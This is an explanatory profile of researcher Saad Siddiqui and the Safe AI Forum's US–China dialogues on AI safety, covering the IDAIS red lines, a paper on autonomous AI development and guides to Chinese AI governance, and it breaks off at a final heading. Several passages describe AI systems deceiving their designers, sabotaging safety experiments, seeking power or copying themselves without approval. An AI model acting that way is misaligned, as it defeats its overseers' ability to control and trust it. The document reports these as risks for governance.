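# Saad Siddiqui on US–China dialogue and cooperation on AI safety

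## Siddiqui, the Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Saad Siddiqui is an AI policy researcher at the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. He studies what the United States and China can usefully discuss about the risks of AI while they compete to build it. He also writes guides to Chinese AI governance. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with seven co-authors, compares US and Chinese policy documents to find subjects for talks.

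Siddiqui has a bachelor's degree in politics and anthropology from Cambridge and a master's in global affairs from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he also completed an intensive Mandarin programme. Before joining SAIF, he was a management consultant at Bain and Company in Singapore, with clients in consumer goods and semiconductor manufacturing. He then worked on cooperation between China and the West on AI safety as a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He is also a research affiliate of the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose profile page, *Saad Siddiqui*, has the fullest account of his background. The latest dated record of his post is from March 2026, when Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance introduced him as SAIF's Senior AI Policy Researcher (I-AIIG, 2026).

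SAIF began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in 2025, according to FAR.AI's page on Siddiqui. Its main activity is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of five meetings since 2023.

### Track 2 talks and how IDAIS works

Diplomats call talks of this kind Track 2. Private citizens from different countries discuss a problem their governments share, and none of them speaks for a government. Unofficial talks that include some officials are called Track 1.5. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a narrower type for AI, in which mostly technical people from US and Chinese institutions discuss catastrophic risks from advanced systems that do not share human aims. IDAIS fits that description fairly well. The participants can explore an idea without committing their governments to it, but for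 the same reason they cannot promise that any government will act on it.

Supporters of IDAIS cite the precedent of Pugwash, the conferences at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with influencing treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and presents IDAIS as a similar effort. He is not an independent observer, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted one of the IDAIS meetings. IDAIS is also not the only such dialogue. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West.

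Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both Turing Award winners; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. SAIF, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, runs the events, usually with a local partner. IDAIS states that SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, though people from AI companies do take part. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher from Anthropic signed the Venice statement.

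Many of the other signatories are governance scholars and former officials, and the distinction between official and unofficial participants is not always clear. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice. A copy of the IDAIS website lists two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, among the Shanghai signatories.

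A meeting lasts two to four days. The participants discuss technical and policy questions and sign the resulting consensus statement, which IDAIS publishes in English and Chinese. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, they also took the statement directly to policymakers and, at the two Chinese meetings, to heads of technology companies. The published accounts contain very little about the drafting and don't show which proposals failed or who objected to them.

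### The five meetings

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The signatories of its statement called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their recommendation that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

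In March 2024 the group met in Beijing, with the Beijing Academy of AI as partner, and moved from spending to prohibitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a list, which the signatories called non-exhaustive, of things no AI system should do:

- **Replication or improvement.** Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
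- **Power seeking.** Act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** Carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

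The line on deception protects the others, because tests for the other abilities are unreliable if a system can hide them. "Unduly" and "substantially" are vague, and the signatories acknowledged that someone would have to turn the lines into measurable tests before systems came close to them. To enforce the lines, they wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to bear the burden of showing that a system would not cross a line. Their boldest proposal was to make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules.

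The Venice meeting of September 2024, held in partnership with the Berggruen Institute, discussed how to stop anyone from breaching those lines. The signatories called AI safety a global public good and made three proposals, which Gardels reprints in full. The first was an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on minimum preparations such as model registration and incident reporting. The second was a "safety assurance framework", under which a model below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above the threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the design keeps the probability of harm low, and independent auditors would check the claims. The third was a set of global funds for safety research and for verification, the methods by which one party can check another's compliance without trusting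 it. The target for these funds was again a third of AI research and development.

The statement from the group's July 2025 meeting in Shanghai cites evidence that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future risk. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference, identifies this change as new and finds that much of the remaining content echoes earlier statements. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the checking, and research into systems that are safe by design.

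The fifth and most recent meeting, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. SAIF ran it jointly with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The signatories asked states to recognise these dangers as a common threat and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) repeats their most urgent forecast, that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed.

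The full text, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), is also the most specific of the five. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay, and to write these into a legal compact because voluntary commitments are not enough. They thought this especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. On biology, they wanted mandatory international screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

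The London topic is probably the easiest of the five for US–China cooperation, which is Siddiqui's focus. A criminal group that shuts down a power grid threatens both countries, and their governments can discuss it without accusing each other. A ban on self-improving systems would be much harder to agree on because it would restrain the two countries' own leading developers.

Siddiqui's documented role in the dialogues is modest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that he "supports" them. IDAIS lists him as a signatory of the Venice statement, and the copy of its website also lists him under the Shanghai statement. Each list has about thirty names, including other SAIF staff. Neither shows who drafted what, so the statements are best read as the joint positions of their signatories.

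### *Bare Minimum Mitigations*: from a red line to a threshold

The Beijing statement forbids AI systems to improve themselves without human approval, but its signatories did not define what would count as approval once AI systems do most of the research. SAIF held a two-day workshop on that problem, separate from the IDAIS series, with 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the result and is more detailed than the statement. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Isabella Duan of SAIF were the core contributors. Siddiqui is one of eleven further authors, who include researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan and Tsinghua.

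The paper sets two thresholds and makes two recommendations to carry out before each. AI agents cross Threshold One when they automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. The test, a thought experiment, is whether the developer would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the paper recommends, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe. This is meant to guard against sabotage, such as an agent falsifying a safety experiment or planting dangerous goals in training data. Developers should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

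Threshold Two concerns speed. AI agents cross it when they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues put rough figures on each part:

| Part of the definition | Figure |
|---|---|
| Quickly | For example, within one year |
| Catastrophic capabilities | Enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions |
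| Little computing power | Less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time |
| Little human help | A handful of people with generic technical skills |

Before that point, developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. The paper acknowledges that Threshold Two may never arrive and offers no specific metric for it.

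Nothing in the paper is binding, and Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". But the paper shows what an unofficial meeting can produce. Starting from one sentence in a consensus statement, a mixed group of Chinese and Western experts agreed on what a developer would have to do about it. Developers would report to their home governments and secure their own software, so either country could adopt all four recommendations without waiting for the other. This avoids the hardest diplomatic problem and presumably made agreement easier, but it also leaves open how each government would know whether the other country's developers had complied.

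### Contact between the large meetings

Much of SAIF's work with Chinese institutions happens on a smaller scale. On 6 March 2026, Heide, Siddiqui and colleagues visited I-AIIG at Tsinghua. Experts from CAICT and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) also attended. CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. SAIF researchers presented work on regulating frontier AI, designing international agreements and checking compliance with them.

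Four days later, SAIF held a workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai with two Chinese university centres and nearly twenty participants. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) records that Siddiqui moderated the session on international agreements. Visiting SAIF researchers argued there that different categories of AI risk need different governance mechanisms, and the group then discussed which forms of coordination China and its counterparts might both accept. The organisers reported "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions" but did not name the actions.

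Later that month, the same Fudan centre published *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026), in which he gives his personal opinions. He argues that the harder geopolitical questions probably need narrowly scoped talks, either bilateral or among a few countries. He also calls for sustained channels between key governments on specific topics, which Track 2 talks can help prepare for but only governments can open.

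### Influence on governments

The strongest claim for the dialogues' influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, one of their conveners. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is not neutral, and he did not name any regulation.

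There is better evidence that Chinese officials have listened. IDAIS reports that senior officials met the scientists in Beijing and "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. The Financial Times, as reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". Around the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and IDAIS signatory, separately met the city's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI points out that the official summaries of those two meetings do not specify which safety risks came up.

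IDAIS describes meetings with serving Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none with serving US officials. In Venice, the policymaker it names is Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The absence of US officials is a notable gap for a project meant to bring the two governments closer, although private briefings in Washington may well have gone unreported.

The red lines have spread more widely outside government than within it. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement in its own case for behavioural limits on AI systems.

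Official talks have since turned to similar topics. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety, and a proposal emerged for a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years earlier. This is only weak evidence that IDAIS influenced the talks, because nuclear powers have used hotlines for decades and a dozen other unofficial dialogues were under way. The evidence would be much better if an official from either government had named an IDAIS statement as the source of a rule, but the organisers' own accounts cite no such case.

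## Siddiqui's guides to Chinese AI governance and safety work

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can give orders to Chinese companies, but CAICT and CnAISDA, whose experts came to SAIF's meeting at Tsinghua in March 2026, cannot. Foreign readers who miss this difference can easily mistake a think tank's report or a professor's draft for government policy. Siddiqui has helped write several guides for such readers. The longest is the *China x AI Reference list* (2025), an annotated reading list he compiled with Gabriel Wagner, Sarah Godek and Sarah Weiler.

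### Who can require what of a company

The CAC writes binding rules, and its main ones for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, date from July 2023. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) classes them as a binding national regulation, though not a law. Public generative AI services go through a security review, and the CAC registers those that pass. By March 2024, the official count of registered models was 117.

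Some later rules are much more detailed. Providers of companion chatbots need a guardian's consent to serve children under 14. A University of Cologne analysis lists further duties, including a special mode for minors with time limits, spending limits and alerts for guardians. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that some major platforms suspended their role-play features while they reviewed them. By contrast, when the legislature revised a full statute, the Cybersecurity Law, in 2025, it added a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in the clause.

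TC260 writes standards, which turn the CAC's broad rules into tests. In a 2024 document, it tells providers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and reach a pass rate of 96%. Standards like this are formally voluntary, but a company that ignores them probably has a harder time in the CAC's review.

The CAC orchestrated the release of the first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. The framework contains principles and general countermeasures. Carnegie Endowment (2025) values the second version mainly as an account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. TC260 issued a third version in September 2026.

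CAICT tests models, publishes research reports and advises the industry ministry. According to the reference list, it has evaluated the trustworthiness of AI systems since about 2019 and large language models since 2023. In *ChinAI #343*, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, Jeffrey Ding took CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety as a sign that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow global developments closely. CAICT's reports are good evidence of what the ministry's advisers think, but only weak evidence of government decisions.

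CnAISDA has the least power over companies. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the French AI Action Summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Its English name describes it as an association and puts safety before development, while its Chinese name describes it as a research network and puts development first (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). "Research network" is probably more accurate. Geopolitechs expected a new international AI organisation to replace it as China's main body for AI safety governance.

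Companies also publish their own safety documents. In April 2025, Alibaba and a state standards institute released a report on how Alibaba tests its models, including a platform that simulates attacks on them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) welcomes the rare detail but notes that most of the practices serve compliance with Chinese rules and that the report does not discuss catastrophic risks. Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* attributes to an industry alliance. Such commitments show what a company is willing to be held to in public, but not what a regulator would do if the company broke one.

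### The China x AI Reference List

The list grew out of a six-week discussion group on AI and China, which a volunteer network called the China & Global Priorities Group ran in 2023. Siddiqui and the other compilers published it in February 2024 and updated it in August 2025, with most of the contents current to June. They worked unpaid and spent several hours collecting sources, which they checked for style, content and method. Ding and two other researchers commented on earlier drafts.

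The reading list covers China's domestic governance, its international diplomacy, and the main Chinese actors and their views on AI risk. Other sections cover the inputs to AI systems, including algorithms, chips, data, money and talent, and an appendix covers the US export controls of 2022 and 2023. Each section lists foundational readings first, regardless of date. The compilers describe it as a longlist for people starting research and do not endorse everything on it.

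The notes under the entries are the most useful part. In some, the compilers give blunt advice. They recommend a short video on how the Communist Party operates only to people who "know nothing", and tell readers new to party documents that they can probably skip Xi Jinping's 2021 speech on science and technology. In others, they weigh evidence, as they do on state funding for AI safety. They know of no systematic analysis of it, but cite a Chinese science foundation's offer of about $70,000 each for six projects, which they call a very small funding stream. Two of the possible research directions for those projects concerned safety. The compilers suspect that AI labs spend more, but say they have no sources to confirm it.

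They are even more careful with a military story. In a widely read article, the South China Morning Post linked the Chinese company Baidu's language model to military research, and Baidu's share price fell sharply. The newsletter Pekingnology published a rebuttal. The compilers warn that Pekingnology has close ties to the party-state and so an interest in defending Baidu, but they find some merit in its case. They think the researchers had asked language models for advice on military situations and had not connected them to weapons. It seems sensible to note a partisan source's interests and still check its claims, as they do here.

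### "China is not a monolith"

The compilers' most general warning is that "China is not a monolith", and they advise caution with any source that claims "China does X". They write that the party-state has immense power but is itself a collection of organisations and people with their own aims.

They apply this to *China's Advanced AI Research*, a 2022 report by William Hannas and three colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The compilers call the report fairly comprehensive but make three objections:

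- Hannas and colleagues imply that China wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level ability, because a system that improves itself would give it a decisive advantage over rivals. The compilers think the quoted policies have a more commercial aim, a larger market share for Chinese firms in new industries.
- The report implies a unified Chinese drive for AGI, although many government and private actors are involved.
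- It misdescribes the kinds of research under way at particular large AI labs.

These errors make the compilers less confident in the report as a whole. The second objection fits what is known about the institutions: an internet regulator, an industry ministry and a city government that wants local start-ups have different reasons to care about AI. The list also includes a study by Oliver Guest that found only modest results from Beijing city's push for general AI. But the notes do not name the labs or quote the disputed policies, so a reader has to search the 78-page report to check the first and third objections.

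The warning also has limits. In April 2025, the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018, where Xi called for faster work on AI laws and for systems for early risk warning and emergency response. In such a case, it is fair to write about what China's leadership wants, but not to assume that every ministry and company will act on it.

Translation also causes problems. The compilers chose many English sources because they expected most readers not to know Chinese, and they call machine translation "useful but imperfect". The term 通用人工智能, for example, can mean AGI or something looser. In a note on a 2023 article by Fynn Heide, SAIF's co-founder, they say it is unclear which the Politburo meant. They describe the article as an opinion piece based on high-level reasoning. The Chinese word *anquan* is also hard to translate because it covers both safety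 and security. A standard on AI *anquan* may deal mostly with political content and data protection, which an English reader who sees only "AI safety" will not expect.

The compilers say that none of them is Chinese, although they have backgrounds in China studies and professional experience with China or AI. They also say they made only a cursory search for material on algorithms, capital and talent. They write that the field is hard to understand even for people who read Chinese and have lived in China, and that readers without that background should be cautious about forming strong views from a few sources.

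### The model AI law and its versions

Scholars' draft laws are especially easy to mistake for official ones. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, has published several versions of a model AI law. A rival group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law released its own draft in March 2024. The reference list stresses that both are unofficial proposals, but CSET's introduction to its translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, presents Zhang's text as a preliminary draft of China's proposed law. When the CASS team released version 2.0, the state-run Global Times ran the headline *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), although academics had issued it.

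Siddiqui compared versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 of the CASS draft AI law. *ChinAI #262* (Ding, 2024) featured the comparison as "Expert Draft AI Law Changelog" six days after version 2.0 came out. Without the changelog, readers of the English translation of version 1.0 could not tell which parts remained in version 2.0.

Version 1.0 of the Model Law appeared in August 2023 and centers on a "negative list". Under Article 23, a National AI Office would list the AI products and services that needed a permit, and companies would only have to file the rest with the authorities. A developer would need the permit before starting research on a listed product. According to DigiChina's English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and submit a security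 assessment. The office would normally decide within 45 days of accepting a complete application. If technical improvements later changed the risks, the developer would have to apply again.

The criteria for the list are narrower than this suggests. The office would weigh a system's economic and social importance and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained it. Article 23 does not mention a system that causes harm without any attacker. Article 4 does require, as a general principle, that humans can always supervise and control AI.

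Version 1.1 followed in September 2023 and covered safety issues and the division of responsibilities in more detail, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 came out in April 2024. Its drafters included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

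Version 2.0 clearly separates the permit system from the filing system, which applies to products outside the negative list. Version 1.0 already distinguished the two, but it covered permits in Articles 24 to 31 and explained almost nothing about filing, so a company with a low-risk product could not tell how light its duties would be. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* explains that the change was meant to avoid compliance burdens that would unsettle the industry.

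The other change concerned open-source AI and intellectual property. Version 1.0 covers both only briefly. Article 16 encourages institutions to build open-source platforms and communities, and Article 10 provides for protecting intellectual property and exploring suitable new systems for it. Version 2.0 added guidelines for companies on open source, and provisions on training data, AI-generated output and the identification of infringement, Global Times reported. Both changes gave developers more certainty while the permit system stayed in place.

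The CASS team released version 3.0 in March 2025. It protects whistleblowers who report serious risks or falsified security assessments, and requires public-sector bodies that develop or use AI to set up ethics reviews. It also lets developers train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless the creators opt out. Concordia AI found few other refinements to the safety provisions. In April 2026 a third group, at Nanjing University, proposed a short "basic law" of principles that more specific rules could build on, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

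The government itself has published no draft. Akin reports that China's cabinet, the State Council, had planned to send one to the legislature in 2024. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* finds AI legislation in the legislature's work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but according to the reference list, the 2025 plan shows no intention to draft an AI Law. Both can be right, since a plan can call for legislation on AI without promising a single comprehensive statute. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* reported on 4 November 2026 that China would speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation, and that it still had no national law dedicated to AI.

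### The China AI Bulletin

The reading list's compilers updated it after eighteen months, which is too slow to keep up with these changes. The 2025 edition predates the companion chatbot rules, the Nanjing proposal and two versions of TC260's framework. SAIF's fortnightly newsletter, the China AI Bulletin, can cover such changes as they happen.

*Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, published by the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), argues that people often discuss international coordination with an incomplete or outdated picture of developments in China. It names three obstacles: the sources are in Chinese, several agencies share the regulation, and no single organisation can easily follow all the technical and policy material. The problem matters for the dialogues SAIF organises. For example, a Western participant who believed the CASS permit system was already in force would misjudge what Chinese developers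 have to do at home and what a Chinese counterpart could offer.

The newsletter covers five areas:

- new models from leading Chinese labs
- Chinese research on technical AI safety
- China's part in international AI governance
- domestic regulation and standards
- export controls and economic policy

Its writers use industry news and primary Chinese sources such as government filings, standards and lab releases. Each issue opens with a summary that takes a minute or less to read. The views are the individual authors' own and not official SAIF positions.

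## How the 2025 paper identified topics for US–China dialogue

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, including Jeffrey Ding of the ChinAI newsletter, compare the United States and China in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The first version is an Oxford working paper dated 20 January 2025. A later version appeared that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

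The topics paper (the name used here for both versions) assumes that a dialogue about a problem has a better chance of making progress if official and corporate documents in both countries already describe the problem in similar terms. The authors collected documents, tagged the relevant passages, judged how much the two countries' understandings overlapped, and matched the promising topics to diplomatic channels.

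### The documents

In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including both government policy and company governance documents. They read them in the original languages, which avoids the worst of the translation problems that the China x AI Reference List warned about.

The 2025 paper left out US state policy, which seems reasonable for a paper about diplomacy, since the federal government handles negotiations with China. But a similar comparison today that used only federal documents would miss an important American law on the most advanced models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

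They also set aside topics that either government would find too sensitive or that were linked to existing tensions. They did this after looking for common ground, so a topic with some overlap could still be left out of the recommendations.

### Tagging and rating

The 2025 paper adapted its categories from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies from many countries. It applied them to individual passages, 430 in all, of which 241 were Chinese and 189 American. There were fewer American documents, but they averaged about 13 coded passages each, compared with about 8 for the Chinese ones.

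Working with passages matters because a label on a whole document can leave out a lot. AGORA's entry for the first version of the Chinese framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, has a one-sentence summary and classes the document as "enacted". A reader could easily take that to mean binding law, although the framework is voluntary guidance. A second editor has also not yet checked the summary.

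Two authors then rated each overlap as strong, moderate or weak. An overlap was strong if documents from both countries showed much the same understanding of a risk or governance approach, moderate if that understanding was partly shared, and weak if little of it was shared. The two raters settled disagreements by discussion.

The authors give no formal measure of how often the raters agreed before they talked. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

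κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters gave the same rating to 80% of topics and would have matched on 40% by chance, kappa would be 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, which most researchers would consider decent but not excellent. Without such a figure, readers cannot tell whether the line between "strong" and "moderate" was obvious or the raters had to argue about it at length. The ratings are best treated as the informed judgement of people who know the documents well, not as measurements.

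### The ratings

The table lists all four strong ratings, the only weak rating for a risk, and three of the moderate ratings. The risks it leaves out were also rated moderate.

| Topic | Type | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency towards users | Risk | Strong |
| Reliability | Risk | Strong |
| Using AI for safety | Governance approach | Strong |
| Convening stakeholders | Governance approach | Strong |
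| Dangerous capabilities | Risk | Moderate |
| External auditing | Governance approach | Moderate |
| Governance development | Governance approach | Moderate |
| Privacy | Risk | Weak |

The topics with strong ratings are fairly uncontroversial. Hardly anyone in either country favours unreliable systems or objects in principle to consulting companies and researchers. The moderate ratings are more informative because they cover topics where the two countries share a concern but differ on what to do about it.

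### An example: chemical and biological weapons

The rating for dangerous capabilities covers any ability that could let an AI system cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or evading human control. Chemical and biological weapons are the clearest example of how the content of a document led to a rating.

The main American source is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It focuses on how much an AI system adds to what an attacker could already do, which safety researchers call "uplift". On the Chinese side, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also covers hazardous chemicals, but treats them as a type of prohibited content, which a model should refuse to produce.

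Each approach leads to a different test. To measure uplift, a tester would compare what people can do with and without the model. To check for prohibited content, a tester would ask the model forbidden questions and count the refusals. A model that repeats a fact about a toxic chemical found in any textbook would fail the content test but provide almost no uplift. A model that refuses every question naming a banned substance could pass the content test, yet still give a user a great deal of uplift by helping them fix a failed laboratory procedure that doesn't name one.

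The two countries share a worry about dangerous AI capabilities but test for them differently. Their officials could agree that AI should not help anyone make a chemical weapon and still disagree about whether a particular model is safe to release. Siddiqui and colleagues call the overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone "quite strong", but they rate the overlap on dangerous capabilities as a whole as moderate, which seems about right given the differences in testing.

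Later Chinese documents suggest that the concern about chemicals was more settled than the other concerns. In 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the government had flagged the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses in its arms control white paper. The white paper did not address AI misuse involving the other weapons in this group, or cyberattacks.

### Four recommendations and who should act on them

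The working paper has four main recommendations, each addressed to different people.

Siddiqui and his co-authors recommend that the US and Chinese governments strengthen their official dialogue on national security. They want it to cover how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. They base this on the moderate overlap they found on dangerous capabilities, particularly on weapons. Overlap is the only thing they rated formally, but they chose a topic with only a moderate rating for the most senior channel, so they evidently also considered how serious a risk is and who has the authority to deal with it.

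One recommendation is that governments and companies together explore technical standards for reliability, robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile conditions) and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail). They could do this through the International Organization for Standardization or a new forum. This recommendation has the most direct support because reliability is one of the two strongly rated risks. Engineers can also discuss test methods without settling larger political questions.

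Industry consortia should include Chinese companies in their existing discussions or set up separate ones with them, particularly on content provenance, which covers methods of recording where an image, video or text came from and whether AI produced it. The strong overlap on transparency towards users supports this idea. Companies also have a practical reason to take the lead, since a label on a Chinese video is of little use if American platforms cannot read it.

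Unofficial (Track 2) dialogues should take up newer approaches to safety and governance, especially those on which there may already be some common ground. Using AI for safety, which received a strong rating, would suit these talks. Experts can try out ideas on which neither government has a position yet, as the IDAIS scientists did with their red lines.

More recent work supports the recommendation on non-state actors. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a deputy director at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls misuse by such actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biology. Xiao also proposes making the two countries' provenance and watermarking technologies work together.

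### How much depends on one executive order

Of the 189 American passages, 161 (85%) come from executive-branch documents, mainly the Biden order. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, the date on the working paper's cover. The overlap identified in the paper was therefore largely between China and an administration that had just left office.

Siddiqui and colleagues reply that US policy is continuous from one administration to the next. This is partly right, because testing powerful models for dangerous capabilities has survived the change of president, at least in broad terms. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. According to Xiao, these emphasise cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use, and promote evaluations of frontier models and close cooperation with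 companies.

But continuity on security does not support the other ratings. Xiao's summary contains nothing on privacy and nothing specific on transparency towards users. A summary this short may well omit things, but if the new documents do not cover these subjects, the strong rating for user transparency has lost much of its American evidence. Without the executive-branch passages, 28 American passages remain, too few to support ratings across so many categories.

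The Chinese evidence has a milder version of the same problem. It comes from more documents, but many of the institutions behind them cannot bind a company. Their interests can also shift quickly. Ding found that CAICT's first safety benchmark, from April 2024, covered topics such as whether models seek power or show hostility to humanity. The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported results only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Someone coding the benchmark would therefore have found an interest in dangerous capabilities in April 2024 and an interest in reliability a year later.

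### Whether "safety" means the same thing

A more basic objection is that the two countries may use similar words for different things. The double meaning of *anquan*, which Ding translates as "safety/security", affects policy as well as vocabulary. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write of the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content, which exists alongside newer concerns about misuse and loss of control. AI Safety in China found that China's first national standards on AI security, also published in 2025, still concentrated on current harms rather than emerging risks from frontier models.

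In its entry on unsuitable training data, for example, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in a single sentence that false or biased data can weaken a model's alignment with values, make its output less accurate and even lead it to produce illegal information. An American reader could reasonably tag that sentence as being about reliability, but a Chinese regulator would also read it as being about controlling what a chatbot may say.

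In the other, starker example, TC260 lists among the risks to AI safety "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the global AI supply chain. The US government presents its export controls as protecting national security, so TC260 is treating a US security measure as a safety risk. Export controls are the sort of topic that the paper's filter for sensitive subjects would remove, but a Chinese delegation that follows TC260's framework could bring them back into a conversation about safety.

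The 2025 paper compared passages in the original languages as well as headings, and it recognised hazardous chemicals as the same danger even when they appeared under a different heading. The method is weaker for broad categories such as reliability, where similar wording can hide different purposes. A dialogue could usefully start with a few concrete cases, for example by asking experts from both countries whether a given model output counts as a safety failure and why.

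### Agreement, value and willingness

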